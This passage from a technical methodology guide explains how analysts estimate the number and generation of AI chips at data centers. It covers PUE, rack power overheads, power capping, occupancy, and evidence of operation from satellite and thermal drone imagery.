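The available figures for China are less precise. *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (Dietrich and Donnellan, 2025) reports that 78% of the Chinese sites in Uptime's survey had a PUE below 1.5, the highest share of any region. The share was only 27% in the Middle East and Africa, probably partly because of the heat. The survey covered 519 data centers worldwide and relied on figures reported by their operators. The result gives no reason to assume that a new Chinese site is less efficient than an American one, but a PUE "below 1.5" could be 1.1 or 1.45.

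All of these are annual values, whereas Epoch AI's defaults of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else are peak values. The 1.4 is based on an Uptime average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW and a SemiAnalysis figure of 1.35 for a typical data center that rents space to AI customers. (*Global Data Center Survey 2025* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) gives the same 1.44 for sites of 20 MW and above.) The 1.2 allows for the cloud companies' lower averages, such as Google's, and for extra cooling in summer.

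The 1.4 is lower than the 1.44 average, though a peak should be higher than an average. That makes sense only if new AI sites are more efficient than the typical large data center, which the capacity-weighted and AI-specific figures suggest they are. The 1.2 seems reasonable for a cloud company's site with evaporative cooling or very warm water. Google's own figure of 1.35 suggests it is too low for a dry-cooled site with chillers.

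Two design figures also support a low ratio for modern AI halls. Meta's plan for its switchboards implies 1.11, excluding losses upstream, and Newkirk and colleagues' calculation for 100,000 H100s implies about 1.18 for a nearly worst-case hour.

### Common mistakes

A company's average PUE can be inaccurate for a single site, especially in summer. Google's campuses had annual PUEs between 1.04 and 1.14 in 2025, but the differences were larger in the third quarter, when the campus in Lancaster, Ohio, was at 1.04 and the one in Storey County, Nevada, reached 1.22, up from 1.09 in the first quarter. Ren and colleagues attribute Storey County's summer peaks to air cooling, since Google's campus in Henderson, a hotter part of Nevada, uses evaporation and reached only 1.12. Dividing Storey County's summer power draw by Google's fleet average would overestimate its IT power by 12%. Even a quarterly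 PUE is an average that hides higher values on the hottest afternoons.

Google's average PUE is a poor guide to new sites because it includes a data center only once it reaches stable operation. In the company's 2026 figures, new campuses in London and in Mesa, Arizona, had quarterly PUEs of 1.26 and 1.22. These values may be high in part because a partly filled building still needs lighting, pumps and energized transformers. If so, PUE should fall as servers are installed, and the early figure is a poor guide to the finished site's peak PUE.

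Davis warns that a cloud company's PUE may not apply to work it runs in a partner's data center. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026), a study funded by Amazon's cloud division, explains that a company that controls both the servers and the building can design them to work together, while a landlord has to provide cooling for whatever equipment its tenants bring. An analyst choosing between a PUE of 1.2 and 1.4 should therefore find out who designed and runs the building.

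An estimate from cooling equipment already excludes the cooling overhead, so dividing it by PUE removes that overhead twice. For the earlier building with 60 chillers, dividing the 70 MW of IT power by a peak PUE of 1.4 would leave 50 MW and cut the count from 33,000 chips to 24,000. The analyst needs PUE only to get facility power, for example to compare the result with a substation, and then multiplies the IT power by it.

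It is easy to confuse IT power with facility power in press releases. Landlords often advertise the IT power that tenants can use, while utilities give the power of the whole site. If a developer announces "100 MW" without saying which it means, the IT power could be 100 MW or, at a peak PUE of 1.4, 71 MW. The power listed for each hall in a lease or floor plan is usually IT power, while the figure in a grid study is facility power.

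**Comparing air-cooled and liquid-cooled sites.** The fans inside a server run on the server's own power supply, so PUE counts their electricity as IT load. Liquid cooling removes most of these fans. Suppose an air-cooled hall uses 80 MW for IT, including 8 MW for server fans, and another 20 MW for overhead. Its PUE is 1.25. If liquid cooling removed all the fans and changed nothing else, IT power would fall to 72 MW and total power to 92 MW. The hall would do the same computing with less electricity, but its PUE would rise to 1.28.

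Liquid cooling also reduces the overhead, so PUE usually falls, but the drop understates the energy saved. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur et al., 2026) simulated a switch from air to warm-water cooling. PUE fell from 1.43 to 1.25, which would have saved 13% of the site's energy if IT consumption had stayed the same. The simulated saving was 37.9%, so the energy counted as IT must have fallen by about 29%. Server fans normally use less than that, so other differences between the two simulated designs probably contributed.

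Zhang and colleagues find that warmer cooling water reduces the cooling system's work but makes the servers draw more power. By using warmer water, an operator can therefore lower a site's PUE while raising its total electricity use.

The PUE and the server overhead used in a chip count have to be for the same kind of hall. The GB200's combined overhead of 1.74 is for liquid-cooled racks, while the 2.03 for older H100 servers includes their fans. Using 1.74 for air-cooled servers would leave out most of the fan power and make the count too high, even if the PUE were right.

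### How much the choice matters

The table applies several of these ratios to a site with 100 MW of facility power and GB200 chips, each of which needs 2.09 kW of IT power.

| Ratio | What it describes | IT power | GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Google's fleet, 2025 average | 92 MW | 44,000 |
| 1.20 | Epoch AI's peak default, largest cloud companies | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 1.35 | Google's peak for dry cooling with chillers | 74 MW | 35,000 |
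| 1.40 | Epoch AI's peak default, everyone else | 71 MW | 34,000 |
| 1.44 | Uptime's average for large sites | 69 MW | 33,000 |
| 1.53 | IES's peak for a hot, humid climate | 65 MW | 31,000 |

Using Google's average PUE gives about a third more chips than using Uptime's. Few analysts would have to choose between the two, because they usually know the site's owner and cooling equipment. For a cloud company's site with cooling towers, a peak PUE between 1.1 and 1.2 is plausible, and the chip count varies by 9% across that range. For a landlord's site with air-cooled chillers, the count varies by 17% across a range of 1.2 to 1.4.

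Other assumptions can change the estimate much more than the PUE can. A load request alone leaves the count uncertain by a factor of two, and a cooling unit's true capacity can be half or twice what a model predicts. Assuming H100s instead of GB200s raises the count by almost half. Identifying the chips or confirming the facility power will therefore usually improve an estimate more than refining the PUE.

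Unlike most of the other assumptions, PUE also has a firm lower limit, which is 1. Even if a site used no power for cooling and lost none in its cables, 100 MW could run only about 48,000 GB200 chips at their full rating.

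## Chip generation and the step from IT power to chips

To estimate the chip count, an analyst divides the estimated IT power by the power each installed chip needs. An H100 needs about 1.45 kW, including its share of the server, the network and the other equipment in the hall. A B200 in an Nvidia GB200 rack needs about 2.09 kW. A chip from the Rubin generation, which Nvidia was shipping in volume by late 2026, needs about 3.6 kW at full power. Satellite images don't show which generation a building contains, so analysts usually infer it from who owns the chips and when the building opened.

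Assuming the wrong chip generation usually causes opposite errors in the estimates of chip count and computing performance. In the earlier example, 80 MW of IT power would supply about 55,000 H100s or 38,300 B200s. Each B200 has 2.53 times the peak 8-bit performance of an H100, so a site with B200s would have about 97,000 H100e. An analyst who assumed H100s in a hall of B200s would overestimate the number of chips by 44% and underestimate the computing performance by 43%.

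### From a chip's rating to its share of the hall

For a single chip, the calculation is:

IT power per installed chip = rated chip power × server overhead × IT overhead

Nvidia's standard H100 server, the DGX H100, contains eight chips rated at 0.7 kW each, or 5.6 kW altogether. The whole server draws at most 10.2 kW, so its server overhead is 10.2 / 5.6 = 1.82. With an IT overhead of 1.14, each H100 needs 0.7 × 1.82 × 1.14 = 1.45 kW.

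In its older database of GPU clusters, Epoch AI used the 1.82 factor to cover network switches and storage too. Its newer method accounts for those separately with the 1.14 factor, so an analyst who uses only the 1.82 will overestimate the number of chips by 14%.

The GB200 rack has a lower server overhead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,833 watts of server power per chip, which is 1.53 times the chip's rating of 1.2 kW. The ratio is lower still for Vera Rubin, the rack that houses Rubin chips. Nvidia lists a maximum of 227 kW for the 72-chip rack, or 3.15 kW per chip, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts the chip at 2.3 kW. The server overhead is therefore 1.37. Applying the GB200's combined overhead of 1.74 to Rubin would give 4.0 kW per chip instead of 3.6, and a chip count 10% too low.

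Published power figures differ even for the same product. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) gives 120 kW for a GB200 rack, a planning guide from Nvidia gives 125 kW, and ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives 145 kW. Epoch AI's figure per chip implies 132 kW per rack. With the same IT overhead, 80 MW would supply about 42,000 chips at 120 kW per rack and 35,000 at 145 kW.

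The IT overhead is harder to check because it depends on how the operator builds its network and how much storage it installs. Epoch AI chose 1.14 after consulting experts and studying Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 rack, and its model of OpenAI's chips uses a range of 1.00 to 1.35. Two other sources give values close to 1.14. ChinaTalk cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that ordinary processors and storage would take 48 MW of the roughly 360 MW of IT power at a 400 MW site, which gives an overhead of 1.15. For Meta's 150 MW cluster, Ardestani and colleagues budget 118 MW for the racks and 9% of the total for the switches that connect them, which gives 1.11 excluding storage.

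To estimate facility power quickly, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5, a factor it derived from the GB200. By that method, each Rubin would need 5.75 kW, and 100 MW would supply about 17,000 of them. Nvidia advertises 40,000 for a site of that size. Lower overhead explains part of the difference, but most of it comes from limiting the chips' power, which is discussed below.

### What the main chips need and deliver

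The table uses full rated power and an IT overhead of 1.14.

| Chip | Rated power (kW) | IT power per installed chip (kW) | H100e per chip | H100e per kW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (DGX server) | 0.7 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Nvidia B200 (GB200 rack) | 1.2 | 2.09 | 2.53 | 1.21 |
| Nvidia B300 (GB300 rack) | 1.1 or more | 2.22 | 2.53 | 1.14 |
| Nvidia Rubin (Vera Rubin rack) | 2.3 | 3.59 | 8.84 | 2.46 |
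| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | – | – | 2.33 | about 1.0 |
| Google TPU 8i | – | – | 2.5 or 5.1 | – |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | – | 1.78 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | – | – | 0.51 | – |

Multiplying the last column by a site's IT power in kilowatts gives its computing performance. An 80 MW hall of Rubins at full power would have 22,300 chips, with a combined performance of about 197,000 H100e. That is twice the performance of the same hall with B200s and more than three times its performance with H100s.

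The B300 is an exception to the usual pattern because it is newer than the B200 and uses more power, but has the same peak 8-bit performance. By this measure, 80 MW of B300s would have fewer chips and less computing than 80 MW of B200s. Nvidia put the improvement into 4-bit arithmetic, which H100e doesn't include. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, ran both chips on the same programs and found that the B300 was often slower. For example, its throughput was 24–27% lower on a language model with 70 billion parameters. Two halls with equal H100e can therefore do quite different amounts of work.

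A chip's name doesn't fully determine its power rating. The B200 is rated at 1.0 kW in some servers and 1.2 kW in the GB200 rack. The B300 is rated at 1.1 kW in an eight-chip server, but the version in the GB300 rack can use more. The two chips in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), both from the H100's generation, are rated at 700 watts for an H100 and 600 watts for one version of the later H200.

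There is less evidence for other companies' chips. Epoch AI found no TDP for Google's TPU v5p or for some Chinese chips. Amazon has not published official specifications for Trainium2, so Epoch AI used the GB200's overhead factor of 1.74 to estimate that each chip takes 871 watts of IT power. Dividing by 1.74 gives the 0.5 kW in the table.

Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* gives 9,216 connected Ironwood chips a performance of 42.5 exaflops (42.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second), or 2.33 H100e per chip. Epoch AI calculates that Google's recent TPUs average about 1,009 H100e per megawatt. At that efficiency, an Ironwood would need 2.3 kW, but the true figure is probably lower because Ironwood was the newest TPU in the average.

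The number format is unclear for some of the reported performance figures for Google's 2026 chips. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports 11.6 exaflops of 8-bit performance for 1,152 TPU 8i chips, or 10.1 petaflops (10.1 × 10¹⁵) per chip. It also says the TPU 8t, at 12.6 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, is about 25% faster than the 8i, which would make the 8i's 4-bit performance 10.1 petaflops as well. Either the 8i runs both formats at the same speed, or one figure is mislabeled and the chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100e instead of 5.1. ServeTheHome puts the 8t's performance per watt at about twice Ironwood's. If that compares 4-bit arithmetic on the 8t with 8-bit arithmetic on Ironwood, the improvement in H100e per kilowatt would be smaller.

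Huawei connects 384 of its 910C chips into a system called CloudMatrix, which uses 600 kW according to ChinaTalk, or 1.56 kW per chip before the IT overhead. Epoch AI rates the newer Ascend 950 at half an H100 and expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e in total. It expects 430,000 of them to be 910Cs and the rest 950s, which implies that each 910C is worth about 0.79 H100e. The older chip has the higher rating because Huawei shrank the silicon in the 950, probably to get more working chips from its Chinese manufacturer. Assuming that a Chinese site uses the newest Huawei chip would therefore not necessarily give the highest estimate.

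### Reading the data sheets

The names of Nvidia's products can cause an error of a factor of two. Strictly speaking, a GB200 is a "superchip" with two B200s and an ordinary processor. The GB200 NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 B200s. Epoch AI finds that when industry sources mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 B200s, but it checks each case against other sources. (The "GB200 chips" in the earlier examples are single B200s, and so are Meta's 83,000.)

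Vera Rubin has the same structure, with two Rubin chips in each superchip. Nvidia's data sheet lists 8-bit performance as 35 petaflops for the superchip and 17.5 petaflops for a single chip, so reading the wrong column would double the estimate. Nvidia also called the rack NVL144 for a while, because it was counting the two large pieces of silicon in each Rubin separately, and then went back to NVL72.

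Nvidia's headline 8-bit figures for earlier generations assume sparsity, so analysts have to halve them. The Rubin data sheet already gives the figure without sparsity, so halving it would wrongly give 4.4 H100 equivalents per chip instead of 8.8.

### Working out which chips are inside

When nobody discloses which chips a data center uses, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying about one quarter before the building opened. For a Microsoft data center that was running by the second quarter of 2025, this method gives B200s. For a Google data center that opened in early 2026, it gives a mix of two TPU generations, v6e and v7.

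The relevant owner is the company that bought the chips, which may be neither the landlord nor the user. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so the relevant purchases are Oracle's. Some owners buy several kinds of chip. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned 3.7 million H100e of TPUs and 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips. About a fifth of Meta's computing power came from AMD chips. For these companies, the owner's name only narrows down the chip type, but the building's design can provide further evidence. For example, Amazon's standard design without visible fans suggests Trainium.

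The lag between sale and operation is uncertain because chip companies record a sale when they deliver the hardware, and the servers may still need assembly, shipping and installation. CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, used to take about three months to install new hardware but had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Technical problems can make the lag much longer. Many GB200 racks delivered in early 2025 stood unused for months because they overheated. Epoch AI allows for a lag of 1.5 to 6 months, and in its model of OpenAI's chips this range alone changes the estimated computing power per megawatt by a factor of 0.83 to 1.16.

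The lag matters most when one generation is replacing another, as in late 2026. In January, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth. By November, Rubin racks were arriving and made up about 17% of the quarter's revenue, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录* reported that the racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. In December, 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, reported that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, or 72,000 chips, and that only one month passed between the first production rack and delivery to a customer.

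For a large building opening in early 2027, the owner and date will therefore often leave two candidate chips. With 80 MW of IT power, the building would hold about 36,000 B300s (91,000 H100e) or 22,300 Rubins (197,000 H100e). An average weighted by Nvidia's sales would be reasonable for a whole company, but probably wrong for a single hall, since operators tend to fill a hall with one type of rack. It is better to report both estimates until a photograph, press release or supplier's statement rules one out.

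Inferring chips from purchases can also become circular. Epoch AI's figures for xAI's purchases come from its own analysis of xAI's data centers, and its figures for Amazon's purchases come partly from its analysis of Amazon's data centers. If it then used those figures to decide which chips the data centers contain, they would seem to confirm any error in the original analysis. Epoch AI therefore uses only the parts of its ownership data that have independent support.

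### Mixed halls, replacements and ordinary servers

Many sites contain more than one chip generation because they grew in phases. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 has 200,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and its close relatives) and 30,000 from the Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300). Together they are equivalent to about 276,000 H100s (276,000 H100e). They would need about 353 MW of IT power at full rating, using the GB200's power figure for the Blackwell chips.

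Suppose an analyst knew the 353 MW but not the mix of chips. Assuming only H100s would give 243,000 chips, which overestimates the chip count by 6% and underestimates computing capacity by 12%. Assuming only B200s would give 169,000 chips, which underestimates the count by 26% and overestimates capacity by 55%. Here the dates of the first two phases are a better guide to chip generation than the latest date, because the 200,000 Hoppers installed in those phases account for about 82% of the power. The latest date would be the better guide at a site where each new phase is larger than the last.

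The average H100e per megawatt of a large fleet of mixed age changes more slowly than that of the newest product. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.5 Hoppers for every Blackwell at the end of 2025, a year after Nvidia started selling Blackwells. That mix works out to 945 H100e per megawatt, compared with 688 for an H100 hall and 1,210 for a GB200 hall.

Operators can also replace the chips in a building without changing its power supply. ChinaTalk assumes a useful life of three years because it says upgrading then becomes cheaper than keeping the old chips, though the chips themselves can last much longer. Halls that filled up with H100s in 2023 and 2024 are reaching that age. Replacing 80 MW of H100s with Rubins would cut the number of chips from 55,000 to 22,300 and multiply computing capacity by 3.6. The substation would look the same, but the cooling might change, because many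 H100 servers use air and Vera Rubin racks need liquid. New pipes or outdoor units at an old building are therefore a reason to reconsider the chip type.

Overlooking conventional servers always makes the estimate of AI chips too high. The IT overhead of 1.14 covers the processors and storage that support AI chips, but a cloud company may also have separate halls of conventional servers on the same campus. If those halls used 20 MW of an 80 MW total, the remaining 60 MW would supply 28,700 B200s instead of 38,300. Conventional halls need much less cooling for their floor area than AI halls, so an analyst can sometimes identify them from the equipment outside and exclude them.

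### Rated power and measured power

Nvidia's documentation describes a chip's power rating, or TDP, as a level for designing power and cooling, and says it "is not a prediction of observed workload power."

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares the rated and actual power use of servers with eight H100s. It combines readings from one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published data from a cloud company that had trained similar models on many servers at once. Even the most demanding training jobs averaged no more than 76% of the 10.2 kW rating, or about 7.8 kW. Estimates of a job's power use based on the rating alone were wrong by 27–37%. A model based on the number of calculations per server reduced the error to about 11%.

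A chip's power draw depends heavily on its workload. Zand and colleagues measured individual B300s drawing 36–53% of their 1,100-watt rating on some image-recognition programs and 95–97% on a larger image model. Their test kept the data in the chip's own memory, so the low readings were not caused by chips waiting for files. Two halls with identical chips could therefore differ in power use by a factor of two.

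These measurements matter most to an analyst who starts from a meter reading. Suppose the IT equipment in a hall of H100s draws 60 MW on average. Dividing by the rated 1.45 kW per chip gives 41,000 chips. If everything in the hall is running at 76% of its rating, the true number is about 54,000. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity across the 99 sites it covers, so the correction could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

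An analyst who starts from the site's capacity needs no correction if the operator reserved the full rated power for every chip. A cautious engineer will plan for short peaks, which the averages above do not show (the Brookhaven readings were five minutes apart). But because power is scarce, operators increasingly plan for less than the full rating.

### Fitting more chips into the same power

The simplest way to run more chips on the same power supply is to lower the power limit on each one. Nvidia's recent chips have settings for this: MaxP allows full power, and MaxQ limits power to the level at which the chip does the most work per watt. On B200s rated at 1,000 watts, Nvidia reports that such settings reduce power use by up to 15% and performance by at most 3%. An operator that uses the saved power to run more chips can raise the data center's total output by up to 13%.

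In the best-documented case, Ardestani and colleagues compared two power budgets for a rack of 36 chips in Meta's cluster, 49.6 kW and 56.2 kW. Limiting each chip to 960 watts raised the whole cluster's output by about 11%. The lower budget allows 13% more racks, so each chip must have lost only about 2% of its performance. An estimate of H100e that ignores the limit is therefore nearly right if the chip count is right.

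The usual formula underestimates the number of chips at Meta's site. Dividing the site's 150 MW by its planned peak PUE of 1.11 and then by 2.09 kW per chip gives about 65,000 chips, 22% below the actual 83,000. The power limit accounts for part of the shortfall. Meta's racks also have less overhead than Epoch AI assumes. At 56.2 kW for 36 chips, they need 1.56 kW per chip, compared with Epoch AI's 1.83 kW. Meta set its budget by adding up the individual components, and it allowed some of them less than their maximum power.

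Nvidia now sells a more ambitious version under the name MaxLPS. Its software checks every few seconds how much power each rack is using and makes the unused part available to other racks. In one test with GB200s answering users' requests, Nvidia cut the power it reserved for each rack from 125 kW to 90 kW, enough for 39% more racks, without reducing each rack's output. In a test with Vera Rubin, the reserved power fell from 136 kW to 101 kW per rack. But 136 kW was already far below the rack's maximum of 227 kW, so the test is weak evidence about racks that need full power.

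The effect on a chip count could be large for a new Rubin site. Nvidia gives an example of 400 Rubins per megawatt at a PUE of 1.1, which leaves 2.27 kW of IT power for each, slightly less than the chip's own rating. At full power, with the table's 3.59 kW per chip, the same megawatt would supply only 253. The count in Nvidia's example is 58% higher than that, but Nvidia claims a gain of up to 40%. The rest of the difference seems to come from Nvidia's baseline, which leaves almost no power for storage and for switches outside the racks.

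The advertised 40,000 Rubins in a 100 MW facility would provide about 354,000 H100e of computing power. The facility would have slightly more chips than the earlier GB200 example with the same facility power, and 3.7 times the computing power. The 40,000 figure is a projection, and Nvidia says it is still testing Vera Rubin.

Nvidia advises operators to size the wiring and cooling at each rack for full power, but to size the building's water loop for the lower MaxQ setting. At a site that follows this advice, the chillers or dry coolers outside can't remove all the heat if every rack runs at full power. Dividing their capacity by 3.59 kW per chip would therefore undercount the chips, even if the capacity estimate were exact.

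The number of chips may also rise without any construction. Training leaves less unused power than answering requests does, so Nvidia expects some sites to start with fewer racks and add more as their work changes. Satellite images from before and after would show the same substation and cooling equipment.

For these reasons, a count based on full power ratings is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate at a new site whose owner manages power closely. At older sites and sites that mainly train models, the true number is likely to be closer to this count. In a partly filled building, the true number can be lower than the count.

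### H100 equivalents per megawatt at the largest sites

Dividing Epoch AI's current figures for the five largest sites gives the computing performance per megawatt of IT power at each.

| Site | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
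| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,209 |

The four sites with Nvidia chips lie within 9% of each other. Atlanta matches the GB200's 1,210 almost exactly, Prometheus matches the GB300's 1,141, and Colossus 2, which has both chips, falls in between. New Carlisle is slightly above the Trainium2's 754. It has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing, so ranking sites by megawatts gives a different order than ranking them by H100e.

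The close matches don't confirm that Epoch AI has identified the chips correctly. Where it lacks a disclosed chip count, it calculates computing capacity from the IT power and an assumed chip type, so dividing that capacity by the IT power just gives back the ratio for the assumed chip. The ratio provides independent information only where the owner has disclosed the chips, as SpaceX has for much of Colossus 2. None of the five is close to the 2,460 H100e per megawatt of a site full of Rubins.

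## Whether the halls are full and running

A building with power and cooling for 80 MW of IT equipment might contain 80 MW of it, or half that, or nothing yet. The calculations up to this point give the number of chips the building could support. To get the number installed, an analyst multiplies by occupancy, the share of the building's IT power capacity that installed equipment takes up:

installed chips = IT power capacity × occupancy / IT power per installed chip

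At 2.09 kW per GB200 chip, an 80 MW building holds about 38,300 chips when it is full and 29,100 when it is 76% full. This occupancy multiplier applies only to estimates of capacity, such as those based on chillers or a substation, and not to a metered peak, which already reflects the equipment inside.

### Where occupancy rates come from

Epoch AI applies this multiplier to Huawei's campus in the Horinger New Area of Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates 286 MW of IT power capacity in four buildings, based on their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 216 MW for the same buildings because it multiplies by about 76%, the reported rack occupancy rate for the whole New Area. Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026, with 170 MW and an estimated 81,000 H100e.

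An average for a district can be far off for one building in it. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes high vacancy in China's data centers alongside a shortage of AI capacity, and finds that AI data centers fill up very quickly. If Horinger follows that pattern, most of the empty racks are in ordinary halls, and Huawei's AI halls are more than 76% full. But a new building could just as well be emptier than average. Epoch AI uses the same 76% for Building 5, which opened between mid-May and mid-August 2026, as for Building 1, which had been running for over a year.

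The rate is also based on racks, while the formula uses megawatts. A district might have 900 ordinary racks of 5 kW each and 100 AI racks of 50 kW each. Its rack occupancy would be 76% with all the AI racks and 660 ordinary racks full, or with 760 ordinary racks full and all the AI racks empty. The full racks would total 8.3 MW in the first case and 3.8 MW in the second.

Occupancy can't exceed 100%, so if the cooling model is right, the three running buildings at Horinger hold at most 170 / 0.76 = 224 MW of equipment, about a third more than Epoch AI's figure. There is no similar lower limit, and at 40% occupancy they would hold only 90 MW. Multiplying by occupancy may also deduct the empty racks a second time. Huawei added several of Building 4's cooling towers after the rest of the structure was complete. If an operator buys cooling only as the racks fill, the number of towers already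 reflects the empty racks.

Leases are another source of evidence on occupancy. SemiAnalysis' China model identifies each building's tenants and tracks signed leases separately from delivered space. Even delivered space can lack servers, particularly in China, where export restrictions limit the supply of chips. The leased share of a building is therefore closer to an upper limit on occupancy than an estimate.

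For Abilene, Epoch AI relies partly on statements from Oracle, which owns the chips. According to its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Oracle told investors on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, representing 618 MW, to its customer. Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips are installed and ready, and it deducts nothing for empty racks. That seems sensible, since Oracle supplies the chips and not the building. But 618 MW is just six times the planned 103 MW per building, so it doesn't prove that every rack is full.

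Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI counts them as running from November 1, because Building 3 took about seven months to go from a similar stage of construction to operation. A quarter of the 824 MW it currently lists for Abilene therefore depends on an assumed start date.

Company statements about construction can be premature. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete, but FAS pointed to an image from earlier that month in which the foundations were still unfinished.

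### Signs of operation in ordinary images

Cottier and Bye first check that a building's cooling, backup generators and parking lots are complete and that construction has stopped, then look for signs of operation. A building that looks finished from outside may not be running yet. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, 2026, but on April 22 Oracle put the operating capacity at 200 MW, which matches only Buildings 1 and 2. An analyst who counted all four buildings in March would have estimated twice the site's actual operating capacity.

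Installing servers probably accounts for much of this delay. Epoch AI allowed three months between the first deliveries of GB200 racks to Abilene and the full operation of Building 1. It also allows three months at Horinger's Building 2, which passed its completion filing in September 2026.

Construction work doesn't show that a site is off, either. Colossus 1 was already running in October 2025, when FAS found what looked like a construction storage lot beside it.

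**Parked cars** suggest that people are on site, but FAS considers them weak evidence on their own. They are more useful for comparing similar buildings. In the March image of Abilene, fewer cars were parked beside Buildings 3 and 4 than beside the two already running, which fits what Oracle said a month later. Epoch AI also distinguishes neat rows of cars from a construction crew's trucks and equipment.

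**Water vapor** is better evidence because it comes from the cooling process. Warm, moist air leaves an evaporative tower, and its moisture condenses into a visible cloud when it meets colder air. An image of Horinger from March 5, 2026 appears to show vapor above some of Building 1's towers and none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. The absence of a cloud proves little, because one may not form on a warm, dry day, and dry coolers and air-cooled chillers never produce one.

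### Why moving fans leave colored ghosts

The way a satellite's camera records color can leave colored copies of a cooling fan's blades in an image. Cottier and Bye call these copies "ghosts".

Many imaging satellites have separate strips of detectors for red, green and blue light. As the satellite moves forward, each strip scans the ground in turn, so the red strip might pass over a fan a fraction of a second before the green one. Software then aligns and combines the three single-color images. Buildings and parked cars haven't moved between scans, so their colors add up correctly. A turning fan blade has moved, so it shows up in the combined image as a reddish blade in one position, a greenish one in another and a bluish one in a third.

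Suppose a 5.5-meter fan turns twice a second and two strips pass over it a twentieth of a second apart. In that time, the fan turns 36 degrees and its blade tips move about 1.7 meters. High-resolution satellites often record color in pixels about 1.2 meters wide, even when their black-and-white images have 30-centimeter pixels, so the movement is just large enough to see. A standard 0.9-meter chiller fan would fit inside a single color pixel, so this sign is much more useful for cooling towers than for air-cooled chillers like those at Abilene.

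Epoch AI used ghosts on tower fans to date the opening of three buildings at Horinger. Its *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes ghosts on many fans, and cars at the entrances, as strong evidence that two of Meta's buildings were operating. This seems right, although fans also turn while engineers test the cooling before the servers arrive. Ghosts on two dates some weeks apart would make a test a less likely explanation.

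The number of ghosts doesn't reliably show how heavily a building is being used, because an operator can run all the fans slowly or half of them fast. The angle between a blade's copies could in principle give the fan's speed, but a fan with six identical blades looks the same after every 60 degrees of rotation, so several speeds would fit the same picture.

### What thermal drones have found

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces emit more of it. So coils and pipes that carry heat out of a data hall should look warmer than idle ones beside them. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to decide whether a site is running.

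SynMax, a company that sells construction tracking, has published several drone surveys. The table compares three of them with the status that IIR Energy, an industry database, listed for the same building. The surveys are from SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* (2026), *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) and *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026).

| Building | Date | Listed status | Thermal image |
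|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, Red Oak, Texas (DC05) | January 2026 | Under construction | Running |
| Nebius, Vineland, New Jersey (DC01) | March 2026 | Operational | Uniformly cold |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin (MKE04) | August 2026 | Under construction | Partly warm |

The database was wrong in both directions. Vineland matters more for a chip count because the building had a full set of rooftop cooling units and had reportedly started up five months earlier. A count based on those units would have assigned 50 MW of capacity to a building that was producing no visible heat. SynMax sells drone visits for $1,000 each, so it has a commercial interest in such discrepancies, but a cold roof in March is hard to explain if the hall below is running.

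A thermal image that shows little heat is good evidence that a hall isn't running only if the cooling equipment faces the camera. At Fairwater, a drone overhead detected no strong heat signal from hall MKE03, although Microsoft had announced in June that its first facility there was fully operational. Units on the side of the building cool that hall, so little of the warm surface is visible from above.

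The neighboring hall, MKE04, has a large array of fans and coils. SynMax found that some sections were clearly warm and others close to the air temperature, and concluded that the hall was running at partial load or still ramping up. That is plausible, but spare units or a control system that idles some sections would produce the same pattern. The drone also flew near midday, when sunlight warms idle equipment and reduces its contrast with running equipment. A flight before dawn would avoid this.

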